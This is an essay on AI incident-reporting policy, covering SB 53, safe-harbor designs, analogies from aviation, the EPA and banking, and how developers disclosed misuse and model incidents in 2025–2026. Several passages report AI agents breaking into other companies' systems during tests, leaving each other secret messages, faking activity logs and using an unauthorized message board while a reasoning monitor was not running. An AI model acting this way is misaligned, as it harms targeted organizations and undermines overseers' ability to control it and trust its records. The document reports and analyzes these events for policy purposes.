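In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a much larger event and a model incident with no malicious user. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report it. The first three of the laws' four categories require physical injury or enormous damage. Only the fourth, on deception, might apply, and only if all of its conditions are met.

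They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have used every means available without trying to hide it. The law's exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. KQED, however, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the harm was far below 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

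California's government reached the same conclusion. On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR's investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the argument that deception was involved stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote. The state's view doesn't appear to have changed. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

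That's a reasonable aim, but a law that doesn't cover an attack by hundreds of agents on another company will miss a lot that legislators would want to know. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### Does volunteering information attract scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena argue that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will be "subjected to greater scrutiny than those that are less cooperative". If they're right, volunteering information puts a company at a disadvantage, and a law requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage.

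The claim appears in a single sentence, with no supporting data. Events after the Hugging Face attack are consistent with it. OpenAI published an account that no law required, and Alabama based much of a subpoena on it. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that California's attorney general also subpoenaed the company. Meta had disclosed no such incident when KQED covered the attack in July, and it faced no questions about one. Days later, Meta disclosed that its own agents had broken out too.

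But OpenAI also had the largest known incident, and its victim had already gone public. A proper test of the argument would compare two companies with similar incidents, one of which kept quiet, but this is difficult because a silent company's incidents are usually unknown. The argument is even weaker for misuse. Congress commended Anthropic for disclosing the Chinese espionage campaign, while governments were much harsher with OpenAI after journalists revealed what it had known about Tumbler Ridge.

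A general duty to report serious misuse would make companies easier to compare only if they all looked equally hard for it. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a reporting duty depends on a company's risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for those, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

### How the laws could cover more

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. They would include surprising events, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if no one had been hurt. Under that test, a developer would probably have to report the espionage campaign and the near-finished biological weapon, but not an ordinary phone scam. If a novel kind of misuse became familiar, regulators could stop requiring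 reports of it.

To keep the burden low, they suggest putting most events in periodic reports and setting fast deadlines only for the most severe. In an urgent case, a company could send a short notice immediately and a fuller account after dealing with the problem. This addresses the Frontier Model Forum's warning that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already.

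Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain more than California requires, which is only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. They would give agencies the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate. A regulator could then ask questions that a company's lawyers would be reluctant to answer in public, such as how quickly the developer noticed an incident and whether it had seen similar ones before.

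OpenAI has asked for a tougher law too. In August 2026, it called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the monitoring to cover conduct that could defeat another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal covers models that nobody outside the company uses yet, so it would add little information about misuse by customers.

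OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, but its change of position fits its interests. It had already received bad publicity for its own incidents, and a broader law would make its rivals disclose similar ones. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said the extra costs could form a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Reporting requirements alone raise less concern about protecting established companies, because SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

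On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes it as the existing law with stronger enforcement and outside evaluators placed inside the companies. It would also cover models trained with a tenth as much computing power. This would include more of the models ordinary criminals use, but the final law's definition of an incident would still determine whether developers had to report crimes committed with them.

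State laws may not last, however. DWT says that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### What aviation learned from protecting pilots

In December 1974, a TWA jet flew into a ridge near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

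The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a program for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database.

A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

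NASA has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 arriving annually in recent years. The program clearly persuaded people to report, but its effect on safety is harder to measure. Fatal airline crashes became much rarer over the same decades, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed. NASA cautions that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them.

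This system collects reports of events in which nobody was hurt and leaves accidents to other investigators. The state AI laws do almost the opposite. SB 53, for instance, mostly requires reports after someone has died. An aviation-style program for AI would collect reports of cases such as a person almost building a weapon.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots, though, because only a few companies host leading AI models, while hundreds of thousands of American pilots could have written a given report. Readers could trace an anonymous account of spies using an AI coding tool to target about 30 organizations to one of perhaps three or four companies. Pooling many cases into statistics would hide the company better, but it would remove the details that help other developers recognize a scam.

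The FAA also lets airlines report their own violations in exchange for leniency, which is closer to what an AI developer would want. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for more than a week, on 1,451 flights, and an FAA supervisor who had accepted the disclosure knew it. Inspections later found cracks in six of the planes. After whistleblowers exposed the arrangement, the FAA sought a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

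Southwest's case shows how legal protection can excuse negligence when a regulator does nothing more after receiving a report. A developer could similarly report a scam but leave the scammers' accounts open. A sensible program would protect only developers that had banned the users they could identify, warned likely victims and started fixing whatever had failed.

### Leniency for polluters

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attaches conditions of this kind. Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly (now within 21 days) and corrects it. The EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

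By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Many violations were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared them with violations the EPA had found itself, and the self-reported ones were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve pollution. Companies may have been hiding the worst violations, or the EPA's inspectors may have concentrated on finding serious ones.

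In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that a facility was more likely to come forward if regulators had recently inspected it or taken other enforcement action, and if state law gave it immunity for what it disclosed. So leniency and the threat of getting caught both seemed to encourage disclosure.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators moved inspections away from facilities that had reported their own violations, and that those facilities went on to comply better and pollute less. The regulators' trust seems to have been justified, although the study can't fully separate the effect of the self-reporting program from the kind of company that joins it.

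Companies that volunteered information to the EPA got less scrutiny, not the extra scrutiny Arnold and Llerena fear, because the agency chose to treat disclosure as a sign of good management. State attorneys general could make the same choice about AI developers, but so far they've mostly treated OpenAI's disclosures about model incidents as leads to investigate.

The 2008 result is less encouraging for AI because polluters knew that an inspector might visit, whereas no agency routinely inspects AI developers for unreported misuse. An offer of leniency alone might therefore lead developers to report only the kinds of cases they already publish.

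### Protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may already protect some disclosures of AI misuse. This federal law lets companies share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government. It shields them from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests. Companies have to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

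If Anthropic sends Microsoft the addresses of servers that a hacker controlled through Claude, the law probably protects Anthropic. The law fits a romance scammer's script or a list of fake journalists much less well, since neither necessarily describes an attack on a computer system. The protection covers only the sharing itself, so a victim could still sue Anthropic for carelessly letting the hacker use Claude. Congress wrote the law for exchanges between organizations and with government, so a developer couldn't safely assume that it covers a report on a public website.

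Legal protection wasn't enough to keep people using the government's own sharing system. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the number of threat indicators shared by 93%. A large part of the drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns. Companies may have shared more through private groups, which these figures don't count.

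The law's protection has also become unreliable. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. A further extension in early 2026 ran only to September 30, 2026, so a company that wants to rely on it must check whether Congress has renewed it since. Lawyers are unlikely to recommend a long-term sharing program that depends on repeated short extensions.

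### What happens when banks have to report their customers

Banks, like AI developers, can see customers using their services to commit crimes. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. Federal law protects them from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer.

This combination produced about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank that fails to report a money launderer may face a huge fine, while an unnecessary report costs it little. Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that excessive fines can make banks report so much that investigators can't pick out the important cases. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, police and other agencies followed up on about 4% of reports at the median bank. That figure may understate the reports' usefulness, because the institute lobbies for banks,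 which would like to file fewer reports, and a report can be useful later without anyone contacting the bank. Even so, an AI developer facing similar rules would probably report every suspicious account.

An AI law could limit this by requiring reports only on cases above some level of harm or novelty, and by letting developers send figures for the rest. Those figures might include how many accounts a developer banned for fraud, how it found them and how long each had been active. A company that hid its worst cases would have to falsify its totals as well.

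### What a safe harbor could cover

A safe harbor for misuse reports could protect the developer completely or only limit how opponents use the report. Under full protection, the credit union member who lost $40,000 couldn't sue a developer that had reported the scam properly, even if it had ignored ten warnings about the account.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act of 2025 would give developers immunity from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, provided the developer publishes documents describing the model and its known failures. This would reward openness, but the bill concerns mistakes in professional work, so it would not protect a developer whose model had helped a scammer.

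A narrower rule could let the member sue but keep the report out of evidence. Federal law already does this for air crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about what caused a crash, but people suing for damages cannot use the Board's report as evidence. They can generally still use the facts its investigators gathered. Unlike the protection described earlier for reports on critical infrastructure, this rule covers reports that anyone can read.

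For misuse, such a rule would let a developer write "our classifier missed these scripts because it checked each message separately" without that sentence being shown to a jury. The member could still demand the developer's records and question its staff, so a careless developer would remain liable. The rule would also correct an oddity in current law, under which a developer that publicly analyzes its failures creates better evidence against itself than one that writes nothing down.

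Suppose that lawsuits account for $6 million of the $10 million loss from disclosing in the illustrative threshold, and that the rule halves that part. Publishing would then cost $5 million instead of $8 million, and the threshold would fall from 20% to 12.5%, a much bigger change than the $1 million fine produced. The real effect might be smaller, because the victim could still learn from a published report which model the scammer had used and what records to ask for, and customers could still leave.

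A legislature would also have to decide how much new information a disclosure must contain to qualify. If any misuse report earned protection, a developer could publish a list of routine bans and claim credit for openness. The EPA's policy excludes violations that the government or a third party had already uncovered or was about to uncover, and a similar rule would stop a developer from gaining protection by rushing out a report the day before a newspaper story. Protection would also need to depend on accuracy, and a company that left out its own failures should lose it.

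### Moving information into private channels

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement already lets developers exchange some information without publishing it. The six companies in the pilot can use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving detection, testing models or preparing for incidents. The Forum built in legal safeguards against antitrust problems. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but it doesn't give the number of reports or any examples of what changed.

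The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from mandatory reporting. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a problem also created a duty to tell a regulator, which is persuasive. The Forum would also limit legal duties to clearly defined harm and leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels. That would preserve most of the gaps that Arnold and Llerena describe, and it would benefit the Forum's members because they'd have fewer incidents to report.

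Private sharing can protect people faster than a public report. If OpenAI tells Google about a scam network on Monday, Google can search for the same accounts that week. But companies outside the group don't receive the information, and neither do the credit unions. xAI and the Chinese developers weren't part of the pilot, so a scammer banned by every participant could move to Grok or Kimi. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

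Private channels may also give a developer a reason to publish less. Once it has warned its competitors, it can feel it has acted responsibly, and a public report then adds mostly legal and reputational risk. Meta may be an example. It took part in the sharing pilot but doesn't appear to have published a report about misuse of its own models. The public has no way to find out how much it shared with the other five companies.

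Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting private sharing only if the developer later publishes the case. A developer could warn competitors and victims immediately, send regulators a fuller account within weeks, and publish a version without sensitive details after six months. The delay would give the police time to act and let the developer change its detection methods. The deadline would also limit how long the case could stay private. Software vendors accepted such limits only after outsiders began setting deadlines for them.

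## Has publishing led to more disclosure or less?

Early misuse reports may have made publishing normal, so that silent rivals felt pressure to follow. Or they may have discouraged disclosure, because rivals saw the bad headlines, subpoenas and lawsuits and learned to keep quiet. That would be a chilling effect, in which fear of penalties makes people do less of something lawful and useful.

| Measure | If rivals imitate | If penalties have a chilling effect |
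|---|---|---|
| Companies that publish | Silent companies start | Publishers stop, and silent companies stay silent |
| Frequency | Reports come more often | Gaps get longer |
| Detail | Reports name more tools, sites and figures | Reports get vaguer |
| Delay | Cases come out sooner | Cases wait longer for lawyers to review them |
| Failed safeguards | Developers admit more | Developers mention bans and improvements but not what went wrong |

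A chilling effect would be easiest to see among companies that already publish, since the others have no disclosures to cut back, and imitation would be easiest to see among companies that haven't published before. Both effects could occur at once.

### Who followed whom

Microsoft and OpenAI published reports of AI misuse in February 2024, and their rivals Google and Anthropic followed in January and March 2025. No other large developer appears to have joined them since.

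The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers had published up to October 2025. It found no misuse reports about Meta's frontier models. It also noted that xAI had said it aimed for "public transparency" about managing risks, but not whether it would report misuse. More than a year later, neither company appears to have published a misuse report.

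Even the early followers may not have been imitating anyone. Google and Microsoft already had large security teams that published research on hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines what Google saw on Gemini with its consultants' work for companies that hackers had attacked. For a company that already writes such reports, adding a section about its own model isn't a big step. But expertise and rivals' example weren't enough for Meta, which didn't follow despite having experienced investigators and years of practice at exposing fake accounts.

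Some companies that publish nothing about misuse may still be reporting it to their governments. The Future of Life Institute points out that Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report users' misuse to the authorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba may do this regularly without the public knowing.

### More reports, but not always more cases

OpenAI published three misuse reports in 2025 and six in 2026, counting its October report on distillation. But the six in 2026 covered only 14 cases, while the first two in 2025 covered 18. Smaller reports can get each case out sooner, so the change in format doesn't suggest that OpenAI became more cautious. The drop in cases might suggest that, though OpenAI may also have been choosing cases more carefully.

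Google's reports became more frequent. The second came about nine months after the first, and the next two followed at intervals of about three months. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the February report "what amounts to a quarterly self-assessment" and criticized Google for casting itself as "the victim and the hero". Even if the reports are self-serving, a regular schedule lets readers notice when one is missing.

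Anthropic's reports became less frequent. It published reports in March, August and November 2025, but the next did not appear until September 2026, apart from the June study of 832 banned accounts. The ten-month gap followed its most heavily criticized report, which is consistent with a chilling effect.

However, the criticism doesn't explain the gap well. The November report led to no known lawsuit, and a congressional committee commended Anthropic for it. The security researchers who complained wanted more information, and the September report gave them some. In it, Anthropic names the malware that suspected Russian spies used and gives the aliases and a web domain of one ShinyHunters affiliate. Anthropic also includes a section for indicators of compromise, which the November report lacked, and tries to assess how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the attacks.

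The more detailed disclosures also took longer to appear. Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. If it stopped the September cases at a steady rate between December and August, the average delay before disclosure was nearly five months. In the meantime, Gambit Security made the theft of Mexican government data public.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

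Anthropic became more open about failed safeguards in 2026. That August it published a risk report, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that outside contractors used to give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use turned off the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw conversations that the classifiers should have flagged.

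Anthropic then used Claude to search the old conversations, and Claude flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also raised its February rating of its models' risk from "very low" to "low" because the earlier assessment had overlooked these platforms.

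A purely selfish developer would probably have kept quiet about the gap, since it hadn't caused any known harm and no outsider seems to have been about to expose it. But Anthropic's disclosure had limits. The company let a version of Claude review a draft, and Claude objected that an entire incident had been removed when it could have been published in a less specific form.

Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly to get other developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable, but its article came out within days of the disclosure, which gave rivals little time to respond.

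### How four developers handled break-ins by their models

In the summer of 2026, four developers had to decide what to say after their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. These were model incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse, but their similarity makes the developers' choices unusually easy to compare.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When they became public | Who made them public |
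|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | July 16, with OpenAI's role following on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | April or later | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Date not disclosed | August 5 | Reporters |
| Google | May | Mid-September | Reporters |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) raised the possibility that it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced a July 19 security alert to its own agents and connected them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day. California alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

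That disclosure was quick, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret. Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement and was analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events from it. By the threshold described earlier, even a purely selfish company would disclose when exposure is that likely.

Anthropic's disclosure was much more voluntary. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started checking its own tests because of OpenAI's announcement. It began on July 23, searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day. The security company Irregular had run those tests, and a misunderstanding had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three victims on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

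Anthropic's disclosure, which followed OpenAI's, is the clearest example of one developer's disclosure leading to another's. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. It also benefited from going second, because it could point out that Claude had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment. But it still attracted headlines such as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). If it had said nothing, it would probably have avoided them, at least for a while.

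Meta and Google did not follow Anthropic's example. On August 5, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company, citing people familiar with the matter. A Meta spokesperson told the site that Irregular had set up the test wrongly, according to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). Irregular said it was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Meta said it was still investigating, in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It may have planned to publish something later, but had not done so when the story came out.

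Some people treated Meta's confirmation as voluntary anyway. That August, a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called it "Meta's disclosure" but questioned whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Meta therefore got little benefit from confirming the story, though denying it would have been much riskier.

*Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents from Irregular in late July. Google made sure the affected companies knew but did not tell the public. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the story after The Wall Street Journal broke it about seven weeks later. During those weeks, Google could see 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI, Alabama subpoena the company, and a senator's office question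 Meta.

Google's silence is consistent with a chilling effect, but Google may simply have thought the incidents too minor to announce. Google says that they did no damage and that Gemini stopped each time it detected that its target was real.

Anthropic's disclosure also made it harder for other developers to keep quiet. Once Anthropic had named Irregular, the obvious question for reporters was whose models Irregular had also been testing. One developer's report can therefore make a rival more likely to be exposed, which gives the rival more reason to disclose. This could happen with misuse when one operation uses several models, as when OpenAI found evidence of a Chinese operation using DeepSeek and Qwen. It's less likely with a scammer who uses only one model.

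Publishing probably also helped in less visible ways. Irregular started its own investigation after working with Anthropic, and that investigation may be how Google found out about Gemini. If so, OpenAI's announcement indirectly led to warnings for three companies that might otherwise never have learned of the break-ins, even though Google didn't publish.

Meta doesn't seem to have become more open later that year. In September, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) revealed a flaw that could have given an attacker access to the virtual computer that Meta's Muse agent used for a customer. An outside researcher had reported the flaw to Meta, which hadn't made it public. In November, *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) described internal posts, seen by Reuters, in which Meta employees complained that Muse had read private Signal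 messages and posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. The first case was a software vulnerability and the others were model incidents, but the public learned about all of them from reporters.

### Did the lawsuits silence OpenAI?

OpenAI came under the most legal pressure in 2026, so a chilling effect should be easiest to see there. But it also faced pressure to publish more. Three days after OpenAI's July announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI added some the following week, when Hugging Face released its own 23-page account, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's update was only seven bullet points.

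OpenAI published its full report on August 26, after the attorneys general had written and Alabama had sent its subpoena. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorized message board in late May, weeks before the attack, and that its system for monitoring models' reasoning hadn't been running on these tests. It wrote that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

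OpenAI's admission of its failures is very useful to anyone suing it for negligence. OpenAI had promised a technical report in July, and breaking that promise would have looked bad, but the report could have revealed much less. So the first subpoenas and letters evidently didn't stop OpenAI from explaining its failures.

OpenAI continued to publish that autumn. In September it released its framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six incidents. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no framework at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. In October, the month eight states sued, OpenAI published its reports on distillation and "false front" operations.

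California's lawsuit is a harder test of whether OpenAI will keep disclosing misuse, because the state used the company's October and November publications against it. But the state sued on November 16, so only about three weeks had passed by early December. OpenAI's misuse reports are often a month or more apart, and the next ones may already have been in preparation. A change in what its lawyers allow might not show up in the reports until well into 2027.

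### Letting outsiders publish

Developers also began giving outsiders more freedom to report on them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the behavior of OpenAI's agents and published their own findings the same day as OpenAI's August report. Anthropic discussed a similar review with METR, including access to every transcript of Anthropic's three incidents.

That autumn, both companies made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently on an agreed range of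 subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements are evidence against a chilling effect, since a company that wanted to hide its problems wouldn't invite in people who can write about them. But they can also help a company defend itself. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson cited its work with independent investigators. A company can allow outside reports because it values openness, wants evidence that it was careful, or both.

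How much the public learns depends on how developers use their right to redact. Readers lose little when a developer removes a few passwords and customers' names, but they may not be able to judge what happened if it removes a whole incident, as Anthropic did from its own risk report. An evaluator can object publicly, but it needs the developer's permission to keep working there.

The agreements may lead to little disclosure of misuse anyway, because the evaluators mainly study how models behave, and customers' conversations raise privacy problems that test transcripts usually don't. If an evaluator at Anthropic came across records of a scam, it isn't clear that she could write about it.

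### Do companies keep their promises to be open?

Outside scores are one possible measure of whether openness is increasing. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government since 2023. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave credit only where a company's own publications showed it had kept its promise.

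The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence gets no credit, so the scores partly measure disclosure. This penalizes companies that keep their security measures secret, which they may have good reasons to do. But Wang and colleagues also point out that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, so the public had little other evidence to judge them by.

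The scores are weak evidence about misuse reporting because none of the 30 questions covers whether a company publishes misuse reports. Meta got at least 60%, though it appears to have published none about its own models. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, before Google and Anthropic published their first reports, and xAI and the Chinese developers weren't scored. Measuring a change would require scoring the same companies again with an added question about misuse reports.

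### What else could explain the changes

Developers may have had more to report because more people were misusing AI. Models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026, and many more people used them. Better detection and larger investigative teams would also uncover more cases. Any of these could increase the number or detail of misuse reports even if every developer ignored its rivals.

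Growing misuse and investment in detecting it don't easily explain why some companies publish nothing. Meta and xAI presumably also had more misuse to find as their models improved. They may have invested less in finding it, but Meta's work on fake accounts suggests it had people who could do so.

New laws may also have encouraged disclosure, since a developer that expects a duty to report may want to practice, or to persuade legislators that voluntary reports are enough. But Google and Anthropic published their first misuse reports months before the EU's reporting duty began and well before California's, and those laws don't cover most of the cases in the companies' reports. The laws may have had more influence on how developers handled model incidents, since legislators began discussing stronger rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

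A stock market listing doesn't explain who publishes either. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company were all listed throughout this period, but only Microsoft and Google's parent appear to have published misuse reports. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing while private. Anthropic's September report was its broadest yet, even though it came out about six weeks before the company's prospectus. The plan to sell shares might still have made Anthropic more cautious during the ten-month gap, since companies preparing for a sale usually have lawyers check their public statements.

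The lawsuits of 2026 may eventually allow a better comparison. States have sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, while the FTC has subpoenaed both. If lawsuits discourage disclosure, OpenAI's misuse reports should become rarer or vaguer in 2027 relative to Anthropic's. But two companies are a very small sample, and Anthropic's lawyers are surely reading the complaints against OpenAI, so the lawsuits could affect Anthropic's reports too.
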